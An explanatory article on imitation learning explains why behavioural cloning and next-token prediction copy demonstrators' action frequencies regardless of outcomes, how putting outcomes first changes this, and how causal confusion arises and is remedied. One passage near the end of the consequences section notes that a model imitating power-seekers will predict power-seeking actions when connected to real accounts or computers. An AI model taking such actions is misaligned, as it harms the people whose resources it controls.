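# Why imitation learners ignore consequences and how outcome conditioning changes that

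## What does an imitation learner learn from a demonstration?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task from recorded examples of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be another program. The simplest and most common form is behavioural cloning, which trains the system to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Engineers have since used imitation for self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and game-playing programs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that imitation is appealing because it can be easier to show a robot how to grasp an object than to write a numerical score that picks out good grasps.

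A recording may show what happened after the choices as well as the choices themselves, such as whether the car stayed in its lane or whether the customer accepted the refund or complained. Behavioural cloning learns from the choices but doesn't use their results. Outcome conditioning is one of several ways to use those results in training.

### Situations, actions and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *situation* is the current temperature (textbooks call this the "state", s). The *action*, a, is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

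A *trajectory* is one recorded run of situations, actions and results. If the heater adds two degrees at each step, the temperatures in a run might be 65, 67, 69 and 71, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The *return* is the total reward from a given point to the end of the trajectory, which is 2 from the first reading and 1 from the last. In many textbooks, a discount factor shrinks distant rewards, but work on language models usually leaves it out.

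A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Lambert's thermostat turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and keeps it off otherwise. Human policies are less predictable; for example, the same driver brakes at the same amber light on some days and not on others.

A policy does not settle by itself what happens. The probability of a whole trajectory, as Lambert sets it out, is a product:

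p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The first factor is the probability of the run's starting state. The π factors are the probabilities of the actor's choices, and the remaining p factors are the probabilities of how the world responded to them, such as how fast the room heats or whether the oncoming car stops.

Large datasets rarely come from one actor following one rule. A log of ten thousand car journeys, for example, includes both cautious and reckless drivers. The *behaviour policy*, β(a|s), is the mix of policies that produced the data, and with enough data one can estimate it by counting how often each action occurs in each situation. The term applies whether the behaviour is good or bad. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses it for whatever policy collected the fixed dataset a learner must work from.

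### The cloning loss

Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples that come with the right answer attached. Here the "right answer" is whatever the demonstrator did. Training lowers a single number, the loss:

loss(π) = − average of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.11 to the total loss before averaging. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. For each example, the training program computes the probability the policy gives the recorded action in the recorded situation, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise it slightly. The demonstrator can be a machine. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), a language model learns with this loss to put jobs in order by copying a search procedure one placement at a time.

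The formula contains s and a but no reward or return, so a recorded action that ended in disaster influences the policy as much as one that ended well.

Whether this is a defect depends on who supplied the data. Murphy says cloning relies on the assumption that an expert produced the dataset, while Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal. These claims are compatible because cloning can run on any record of behaviour but needs an expert's data to produce a policy worth having.

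Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe exactly how far an imitation learner's expected score can fall short of the demonstrator's, in the worst case over all ways of scoring trajectories between 0 and 1. When each situation contains the full history, as it does in text, this shortfall equals the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over trajectories, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. A learner that reproduces the demonstrator's distribution exactly therefore does no better and no worse than the demonstrator on every such measure, including measures that nobody thought to write down.

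Cloned policies can also fail simply because they copy the demonstrator inaccurately. A driving policy that steers slightly wrong reaches parts of the road that no demonstrator visited, where it has little data to guide it, and its errors build up. Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss above can keep the errors from growing with the length of the task, provided that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy and the total reward stays within a fixed range. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the errors can grow with length when the model can't represent that policy. Ignoring consequences is a separate problem, because even a perfect copy of the demonstrator has it.

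### Text as a record of choices

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training lowers the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this as the fundamental training objective of modern language models.

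The loss for next-token prediction is the cloning loss, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Rohatgi and colleagues formally describe next-token prediction as behavioural cloning in a world where each new situation is the old text with the chosen token added at the end. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the text.

This holds for single tokens in any text, and in text that describes people doing things it also holds for whole actions. For example, an invented news item might read, "Late for work, the driver overtook on the bend. An oncoming lorry hit the car." The words "overtook on the bend" report an action, and the words before them give the situation. The probability of the phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the sum of the token losses. Training that lowers those losses makes the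 action more probable in that situation. The model clones the behaviour of drivers as writers describe them, which will differ from the behaviour of drivers on the road because news reports seldom mention uneventful overtaking.

A language agent is a model that acts by issuing commands or calling software tools, so its transcripts contain its literal actions, along with the computer's replies. For such agents, behavioural cloning typically means further supervised training on transcripts from people or from a stronger model, according to *Aviary* (2024), a study of agents on scientific tasks. *Aviary* used cloning to start training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could not produce successful transcripts by itself. In Lambert's account, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions in dialogue form, is also imitation of selected examples. Developers then commonly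 apply reinforcement learning, so cloning explains a modern assistant's initial behaviour but only part of its final behaviour.

### A hundred decisions

The differences between methods are easy to compute by hand on a small, invented dataset. In this dataset, one situation occurs a hundred times, and each time a demonstrator picks one of three actions. Each trajectory is a single decision, so the return is the reward for that decision.

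| Action | Times demonstrators chose it | Returns | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 70 | 0 every time | 0 |
| Safe | 20 | 1 every time | 1 |
| Gamble | 10 | 2 five times, −4 five times | −1 |

The behaviour policy chooses habit 70% of the time, safe 20% and gamble 10%, and it earns 0.1 on average. The best policy always chooses safe and earns 1. In the table, the most common action is not the best one, and the action with the highest single return, 2, has the worst average.

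A perfect clone of these demonstrators reproduces their proportions and their average of 0.1. A reinforcement learner would behave differently in the same situation because it receives the rewards and is trained to maximise them. In the standard technique, the policy gradient, the system acts, collects a return, and shifts its parameters in the direction that makes that action more probable, multiplying the shift by the return. Behavioural cloning uses the same direction but fixes the multiplier at 1 and applies it to somebody else's actions instead of the learner's own.

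Suppose the reinforcement learner starts from the demonstrators' proportions. Practitioners usually subtract the average return from each return, which Lambert notes makes learning less noisy without changing its expected direction. The difference estimates the *advantage*, or how much better an action does than the average action in the same situation. The average here is 0.1, so the advantages are +0.9 for safe, −0.1 for habit and −1.1 for gamble. On average, the first update raises the probability of safe and lowers the other two. A lucky gamble can push a single update the wrong way, but over many trials the −4s outweigh the 2s, and the policy moves towards always choosing safe.

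This form of reinforcement learning needs an environment to act in, but many datasets contain only recorded behavior. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to bring outcomes into imitation. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) groups these methods into conditional, weighted and filtered imitation. Conditional imitation, or outcome conditioning, trains a model to predict the action from the situation and the outcome that followed. The user then specifies the outcome they want. Weighted imitation, such as reward-weighted regression, counts each example in proportion to its reward or a function of that reward. Filtered imitation uses only the examples that pass a test of success.

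### Predicting consequences and choosing by them

A language model that clones behaviour can still contain a lot of information about consequences. The news item describes the lorry as well as the overtaking, and the model trains on both. In the product above, a pure cloning learner fits only the π factors, while a model trained on whole transcripts also fits the world's responses.

Adding returns to the hundred decisions need not change which actions the learner chooses. If we write each decision as a line of text with the action first and the return second, such as "habit 0", "safe 1" or "gamble −4", a next-token predictor that fits these lines perfectly begins with "habit" 70% of the time, "safe" 20% and "gamble" 10%. After "safe" it predicts 1 with certainty, and after "gamble" it gives 2 and −4 equal chances. The model now has all the information needed for a good decision, but it still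 begins with "habit" most often because training fits the first word to the demonstrators' words and the number to the recorded returns. No term in the loss makes a word more probable because a good number follows it.

Some researchers deliberately train agents to predict the consequences of actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) is motivated by the case of an agent that learns to book flights from expert demonstrations of successful bookings, and so has no examples of what a website does after a wrong entry. In the paper's method, the agent proposes its own actions at points along the expert's path, carries them out, and trains on predicting the resulting page. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) includes a variant that doesn't use an expert. The base model attempts each task four times, and the training set includes three action-response pairs from the highest-scoring attempt.

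This may well improve the agent's choices, since the same parameters produce both the predictions and the actions. But the influence is indirect, and an agent can lower its prediction loss by describing an error page accurately and still make the entry that causes the error. Making the choice depend on the prediction requires something that connects them, such as a procedure that has the model predict the return of each action and then picks the action with the highest.

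*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that helps to separate the two abilities. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. Suppose we swap the returns of habit and safe in the table, leave the counts alone, and train everything again. The next-token predictor learns the new returns, writing 1 after "habit" and 0 after "safe", but its first word is still "habit" 70% of the time. Habit is now the best action, but the predictor favors it only by coincidence, whereas a reinforcement learner would have moved from safe to habit because of the swap.

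The counts would probably change in real data, unlike in a made-up table. People who found that habit now led to good outcomes would choose it more often, and a clone trained on their later decisions would do the same. Outcomes therefore affect an imitation learner indirectly, through the judgement of the people it copies. A model trained on careful drivers brakes at red lights because the drivers had reasons to brake. But when demonstrators act from habit, or have not yet noticed that an action goes badly, the cloning loss itself provides no correction.

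## Why does a bad ending not make a model copy an action less?

A model trained on news reports trains on both the overtaking and the crash that followed, but the crash doesn't make it copy the overtaking less. This is because the training loss has one part for the action and another for the outcome, and the part for the action doesn't depend on the outcome.

### Splitting the loss

Suppose that every training example gives a situation s, an action a and an outcome o, in that order. The probability that a model assigns to the whole example is the probability of the situation, times the probability of the action in that situation, times the probability of the outcome after both. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

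log p(s, a, o) = log p(s) + log p(a|s) + log p(o|s,a)

Training raises the average of this sum over the dataset. The term log p(s) does not affect the choice of action. The action term, log p(a|s), is the cloning loss with its sign reversed. The outcome term, log p(o|s,a), measures how well the model predicts the result. A model flexible enough to fit both the action and outcome terms can maximize each one separately.

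For a single situation, the average action loss adds up the possible actions, weighting each by how often the demonstrators chose it:

action loss = − Σ β(a|s) log p(a|s)

The weight on "gamble" counts every example in which somebody gambled, whether they won or lost, so the outcomes drop out of the sum. A standard identity then shows where the minimum lies:

action loss = H(β) + KL(β‖p)

H(β) is the entropy of the behaviour policy, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrators' choices are. Training cannot change it. KL(β‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrators'. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The model therefore minimises its loss by giving each action a probability equal to its frequency in the data, whatever happened afterwards.

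A perfect clone of the hundred decisions chooses habit, safe and gamble with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and earns 0.1 on average. Its action loss is 0.80, using natural logarithms. Its outcome loss is zero after habit and safe, whose returns never vary, and 0.69 after gamble. Gamble makes up a tenth of the lines, so it adds 0.07, for a total loss of 0.87. A model that chose safe with probability 0.98 and the other two actions with probability 0.01 each would earn 0.97 on average, but its action loss would be 3.69. Further training would pull it back towards the demonstrators' proportions.

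If losing the gamble returns −1,000 instead of −4, the gamble's mean return falls from −1 to −499, and the clone's average return falls from 0.1 to −49.7. The clone still gambles 10% of the time because the demonstrators did. Only the model's outcome prediction changes. After "gamble", it now gives even chances to 2 and −1,000. If we treat each return as a single label, the model's total loss stays at 0.87, because the losing outcome has a new label but the same probability.

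A training step on the line "gamble −1000" raises the probability of "gamble" exactly as much as a step on "gamble 2" would.

A learner can repeat actions that ended badly even when it copies without error. Causal confusion is a copying error in which the learner acts on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

### Why the model gains nothing by choosing differently

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this property consequence-blindness. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions don't change what comes next in it. The model therefore gains nothing by predicting an action for the sake of its effects.

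The model doesn't learn to copy an action less even when that action makes returns harder to predict. Gamble is the only action in the table with an uncertain return, so a record with fewer gambles would be easier to predict. But during training the model predicts each return from the action the demonstrator took, regardless of the probability it gave that action. Giving "gamble" a lower probability would therefore raise the action loss without lowering the outcome loss. A commenter on the essay makes the same point with triplets (x, z₁, z₂), where a model predicts z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and the true z₁. Even if z₁ = 0 always leads to z₂ = 0, while z₁ = 1 leads to something complicated, training doesn't push the model to predict z₁ = 0 more often.

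Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a broader claim about language models in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says they learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", which accurately describes the action term. He adds that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. That goes too far for text that reports results, since the outcome term trains the model to predict them. When Patel points out that a model can describe a user's likely reply, Sutton answers that the model will not change if the actual reply is different. This is a separate complaint, about whether a model keeps learning once it is in use.

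A narrower version of Sutton's doubt has better support. The outcome term covers what happened after the *demonstrators'* actions, which may differ from what would happen after the model's own. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a trader with private information who buys before a stock rises, sells before it falls, and always makes a profit. If the records leave out the private information, a model trained on them correctly learns that profit follows every purchase and sale. When the model trades by itself, it chooses without that information and loses half the time, but still predicts a profit. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes this error.

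In his follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel concedes that language models are not specifically trained to model how their actions will affect the world. He also argues that imitation is reinforcement learning with very short episodes, because the model guesses one token and receives a reward according to how well it predicted the true one. This is a fair description of the loss, but the reward is still for matching the writer, so a correctly predicted gamble earns the same reward whether the gambler went on to win 2 or lose 1,000.

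More elaborate imitation methods can have the same problem. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a method that infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains the language model to maximize it. The paper reports better task performance and more varied outputs than with behavioural cloning. However, a reward inferred only from the hundred choices would be highest for the habitual action, because the demonstrators chose it most often.

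### Predictors or imitators

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that models trained by next-token prediction, such as GPTs, can become more capable than the people they copy, even if they copy human actions at human frequencies. One of its examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Other text reports experimental results that nobody could have foreseen. Predicting text can therefore be much harder than writing it, so a model can keep lowering its loss by improving beyond the writers' own ability.

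Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that point but disputed the title. One objected that a prediction task does not establish what kind of system the training produces. Another said "imitator" was the more useful word for predicting what a model will write, for instance that it will probably fail on a modified algorithm unlike anything on the internet. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation cannot produce abilities that the writers of the training text lacked. A later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that the emphasis on next-token prediction confuses levels, since people are predictors of their next sensation in the same sense.

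Splitting the loss resolves part of this dispute. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a model trained on doctors' case histories, which might learn to predict what happens to patients better than the doctors could. Suppose the doctors gave an ineffective drug in nine cases out of ten. A perfect predictor of their notes would, in nine cases out of ten, write that the doctor prescribed the drug, and then forecast very accurately that the patient would not improve. It would still prescribe exactly as badly as the doctors, even though it forecast outcomes better than they did.

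### What the frequencies already contain

When demonstrators choose actions by their consequences, a model that copies them picks up their judgement. The game-playing program AlphaZero, which habryka and dxu discuss in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, is a strong example. Its neural network learns to imitate the move probabilities produced by a search through possible continuations of the game. The search selects moves by their consequences, so the network learns to favour those moves by copying the search.

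This works best when the imitator has the same weaknesses as its demonstrators. habryka points out that people have learned from feedback to avoid the thinking mistakes they are prone to, but a language model is prone to different ones. For example, a model that can only take in a limited stretch of text would benefit from restating the problem before it falls outside that stretch. People rarely need to do this in writing, so a model that imitates them would rarely do it either. habryka guesses that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach the habit.

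Text adds a further selection effect, because only some of what people do gets written down. *Narrative pre-construction*, a linguistics paper, describes storytellers as starting from the most reportable event and working backwards through its causes. People therefore write about overtaking more often when it ends in a crash than when it doesn't.

This kind of selection can make a harmful action *more* common in the data, because a bad ending makes the action worth writing about. Suppose writers report all five lost gambles in the table but only one in five of the other decisions. The written record then contains 14 habits, 4 safes and 6 gambles. A clone of the record gambles 25% of the time instead of 10%, and its average return falls from 0.1 to about −0.08.

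Selection can also work in the other direction once models train on text that earlier models produced. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that the training data then depends on what models do, so consequence-blindness no longer fully holds. For instance, if people publish the programs that worked and delete the rest, the next model will train on a higher proportion of working programs.

### When the outcome comes first

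The action term uses all the text before the action, and that text may reveal how things end. The linguistics paper *Temporal coherence and defeasible knowledge* contrasts "Max took an aspirin. He was sick" with "Max took an overdose of aspirin. He was sick." The two examples have nearly the same form, but the sickness came before the aspirin and explains it in the first, while it results from the overdose in the second. Only the second example presents the events in the order they happened.

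A next-token predictor follows the order of the text. If the outcome comes before the action, the same total probability splits differently:

log p(s, o, a) = log p(s) + log p(o|s) + log p(a|s,o)

The last term now depends on the outcome. By Bayes' rule, its best value is

p(a|s,o) = β(a|s) × p(o|s,a) / p(o|s)

so an action becomes more probable after the outcomes it tends to produce. If we rewrite the hundred decisions with the return first, as "0 habit", "1 safe", "2 gamble" and "−4 gamble", each return identifies its action with certainty. The return now accounts for the whole loss of 0.87, and the action adds nothing.

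The model always writes "gamble" after "−4", but it did so 10% of the time when the action came first. A bad ending that appears in advance therefore makes the bad action more likely. Similarly, a headline such as "Two hurt in collision on mountain road" makes overtaking more likely in the story below it. A genre can have the same effect more loosely. If a story opens like a horror film and somebody hears a noise in the cellar, they are likely to go down and look. A well-known failure can also have this effect, so a history of a bank that readers know collapsed is likely to describe some reckless lending.

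Chess records are a convenient case because the standard format puts the result in a header above the moves. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes language models trained on games written as single lines, each starting with the result and, in some versions, the players' ratings. One of its datasets contained 2.19 million games. To get a general language model to play, Nicholas Carlini gave it a header with the names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, very high ratings and a result line, followed by the moves so far. He reports that the ratings made little difference, though he did not run a controlled comparison.

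Putting the return before the action doesn't by itself improve the model's choices. If the model also has to write the return, it writes "0" 70% of the time and continues with "habit", so it chooses each action as often as before. The proportions change only when someone else supplies the return.

### One network for both predictions

A real network uses the same parameters to fit the action and outcome terms, so fitting one can affect the other, which the argument so far has ignored. Training a network to predict a late token better also adjusts the computations it performs at earlier tokens. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites research on how models recall facts, which found that a model starts retrieving the Eiffel Tower's location after reading "The Eiffel Tower", even though the next word is probably "is".

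In informal experiments described in the essay, sharing had a measurable benefit. The experimenters trained four ordinary models and four in which they blocked these adjustments to earlier computations, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking them did little harm in the smallest model and more in larger ones. The essay gives no figures for the effect and describes the work as preliminary.

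A network with limited capacity may therefore lose some accuracy on actions in order to predict outcomes better. Its policy would then match the demonstrators' action frequencies less closely, but would not necessarily choose better actions. The commenter who proposed the triplets argues that training may make a component shared by both predictions compromise between z₁ and z₂, but does not push it to change the model's choice of z₁ in order to influence z₂.

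Learning about outcomes can matter more in unfamiliar situations, where the data contains no action frequencies to copy. Suppose a model has never trained on anyone deciding whether to eat a certain rare mushroom, but has trained on a botany text that describes it as deadly and on many stories in which people refuse food they know is poisonous. If the model represents the rare mushroom as similar to other poisonous ones, it will probably predict a refusal. Knowing that the mushroom is deadly then changes the predicted action through generalisation, and the direction of the change depends on how people in the data treated similar dangers. If the data came mainly from stories about poisoners and their victims, the same knowledge could make the model more likely to predict that someone eats the mushroom.

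The result describes the minimum of the loss, which a trained network may not reach. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the model class contains a good policy but cannot represent the demonstrator, and minimising the log loss fails to find a useful policy. Foster and colleagues expect that compounding errors in real language models come from problems with, for example, the architecture, data or optimisation, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

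Whether a particular trained model ignores the effects of its actions is therefore an empirical question. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes a test in which the model repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the model's reward now and raises it at the next step, so a model that disregards the future effects of its choices has no incentive to cooperate.

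### Copying people who think ahead

Some demonstrators write down their reasoning before they act. A model that copies them also writes about consequences, and this text becomes part of the input for its next prediction. Even without written reasoning, predicting what a careful person will do may require some looking ahead. For example, to predict a strong chess player's next move, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply.

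Suppose that the 20 people who chose safe each first wrote, "Gambling loses on average and safe always pays," while the other 80 wrote nothing. A perfect clone writes this sentence 20% of the time and then always chooses safe. When it writes nothing, it chooses habit 87.5% of the time and gamble 12.5%. Overall, it still chooses habit 70% of the time, safe 20% and gamble 10%, and earns 0.1 on average. But if a user puts the sentence in the prompt, the clone chooses safe every time and earns 1.

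A model that has copied many such comparisons may also learn to compare returns in general and pick the best one. It could then respond sensibly to a prompt that lists returns it has never seen, including a loss of 1,000. Its sensitivity to consequences comes from the procedure it copied, so it also copies that procedure's faults. If the gamblers had written "I've lost four times, so I'm due a win" before each bet, a clone would reproduce that reasoning and then gamble.

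*How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a consequence-blind predictor of people who seek power will still predict power-seeking actions. Those actions serve the goals of the person the model is imitating, and the prediction loss doesn't require the model to want power itself. Someone who connects the model to a bank account or a computer would still have to deal with those actions.

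## Why do imitation learners act on the wrong cue?

The cloning loss ignores what an action leads to, so even a perfect clone of the hundred decisions still gambles. Imitation can also fail because the learner gets the expert's reason for acting wrong. The learner may respond to something that usually accompanies the expert's action, such as a light on the dashboard, instead of the actual reason. This error, called causal confusion, makes the learner a poor copy that can fail even when every demonstration was excellent.

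### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two driving models that learn from the same recordings. Model A's input is an image of the windscreen and dashboard. Model B gets the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded driver's actions accurately, but only B drives well on the road. A fails because it has learned to brake only when a light on the dashboard is on, and that light comes on as soon as the driver brakes.

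Braking usually lasts for many frames of video. If the light is on in one frame, the driver was braking a moment ago and probably still is, so the light predicts the recorded action very well. It misleads only in the few frames where the driver starts or stops braking. When A drives, however, its own braking controls the light, so if the light is off, A doesn't brake, which keeps the light off.

A drives worse than B even though it has more information. In ordinary supervised learning, a misleading correlation often does little harm because it also holds in the test examples. But an imitation learner takes over from the expert, so the light follows the learner's actions instead of the expert's. Testing the model on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because the expert was driving in those too.

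Causal inference distinguishes observing that a variable has the value x from setting it to x, which is called an *intervention* and written do(x). In the recordings, p(brake | light on) is high. If an experimenter switched the light on at random, the expert would still brake only for pedestrians and other hazards, so p(brake | do(light on)) would be no higher than the expert's overall rate of braking. A policy that relies only on the causes of the expert's actions keeps working when the learner takes over.

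To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input of two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and the one-legged robot Hopper, and three Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies trained without this addition earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the extra number made the policy better at predicting held-out expert actions but worse at playing.

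Wang and colleagues compared two driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One received overhead images and the car's recent positions, and the other received only the images.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

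The model with the extra history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far. Its collision count varied widely (±5.72), so the difference in collisions is less certain than the difference in distance.

### Asking the expert again

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed to limit how far a learner's errors build up once it strays from the situations the expert visited. In its simplest form, DAgger works as follows:

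1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

In the brake light example, model A would drive towards a pedestrian without braking, and the expert would label those frames "brake". The dataset would then contain many frames where the light is off but braking is right, so the light would no longer be a reliable cue.

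Ross and colleagues show that if a cloned policy errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert visits, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, assuming each step's penalty is between 0 and 1. If the error rate is instead ε in the situations the policy itself reaches, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the two limits are 10 and 0.1. But if the policy can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the two limits are then equal.

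*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, still introduces DAgger as the method for this problem. DAgger's main drawback is that the expert has to say how they would steer a car they aren't controlling.

### Testing which inputs matter

Finding the false cue first can save much of that effort, but statistics from the recordings alone may not identify it. A standard test for whether the expert used an input is whether it still carries information about the action once we know the previous situation and action. In MountainCar with the added cue, each input carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, but less than 0.03 bits after accounting for the previous situation and action. This result wrongly suggests that the expert used none of the inputs. The test fails because the car's position and speed follow exactly from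 the previous step, so they add no new information.

De Haan and colleagues find the causes by experiment instead. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network on random subsets of the inputs and tell it which inputs are present. After training, choosing a subset gives a policy that uses only those inputs.

They then search for the best subset of inputs in one of two ways. If the policy can act in the environment, they run it with different subsets and record the total return of each run. A linear regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the return, and later runs favour the more promising subsets. If an expert is available, they collect situations where the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do, and choose the subset whose policy best matches the answers.

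On MountainCar and Hopper, both searches picked the correct inputs. The search that ran the policies reached rewards close to those of a policy without the false cue after tens of runs. The search that queried the expert partly closed the gap with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, only running the policies worked. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

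The search also needs inputs that keep causes and false cues separate. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs together lowered the reward after 30 runs from −137 to −145, and the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165. A camera image mixes everything in the scene, so for the Atari games the researchers first had to train another network to separate the image into parts.

### Repeating the last action

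The previous action is a particularly common false cue. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call relying on it the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so it makes sense to give a driving model several recent frames. But those frames also reveal what the driver has just done.

Suppose a recording has 50 steps of braking at a red light, then 50 steps of accelerating once it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 98 of the 99 steps after the first correctly. Its one mistake is at the switch from braking to accelerating, so a car it controlled would wait at the light forever.

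Wen and colleagues looked for copying by cloning experts on six simulated robot tasks. The clones received two successive observations of the robot's joint positions but not its velocities. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The clones were easier to predict than the experts on all six tasks. On Hopper, the squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Some clones on HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

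Their remedy trains the policy against a second network. The policy first converts its observations into an internal summary. The second network learns to predict the previous action from this summary and the current action, while the policy learns to make that prediction impossible. Because the second network already has the current action, the summary can keep any information that the previous and current actions share. The method also limits the total amount of information in the summary.

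| Average reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Clone with two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Clone trained against the opponent | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 expert queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The extra observation helped on these tasks, but much of the benefit came only when the training discouraged copying. Prediction error was also misleading on Hopper. The policy trained with the opponent but without the limit on total information had about ten times the ordinary clone's error in predicting expert actions, yet it earned 683 compared with the clone's 293. The method did not yet give significant improvements when the inputs were images.

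Simulated driving has a related failure called the inertia problem. A car stopped at a red light stays still in almost every frame, so low speed predicts not accelerating. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that cloned policies stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. With more training data, more runs failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. In most test conditions, a model trained on 10 hours of driving did better than models trained on 50 or 100.

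Simply removing the speed reading would leave the driver without information it needs to decide whether to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to predict speed from the image as well as to drive. This encouraged it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as traffic lights and open road. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It barely changed in regular traffic, from 54% to 56%, and the inertia problem still occurred.

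A more general approach is to stop the policy from depending on any single object. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a Pong policy that relied on the displayed score to choose its moves. The paper's method randomly hides groups of similar-looking image regions during training, and it requires no expert queries or practice in the games. In tests on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, it raised the mean score from 73% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. The median rose only from 44% to 51%.

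### Is the problem really causal?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that these failures are a form of covariate shift, in which the learner's inputs in use differ from those in training. Feedback makes the shift worse. If a car brakes by mistake, its input at the next step includes "braking" as the previous action, so it brakes again.

Spencer and colleagues object mainly that the learners in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert. In that case p(a|do(s)) = p(a|s), and a flexible enough model with unlimited data from every kind of situation would recover the expert's policy. In the brake light example, the recordings include frames where the driver starts braking while the light is off, but these are so rare that a model can get them all wrong and still have a low average error. Spencer and colleagues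 therefore blame limited data or a model that can't represent the expert's policy.

On this view, the right remedy depends on the model and on which situations the expert's recordings cover. If the model can represent the expert's policy, plain cloning works with enough data. If it can't, but the expert sometimes visited every situation the learner will reach, a simulator can replace further questions to the expert. Running the learner in the simulator shows which situations it reaches most often, and training gives more weight to recordings of them. If the learner reaches situations the expert never visited, it has to ask the expert again, as in DAgger.

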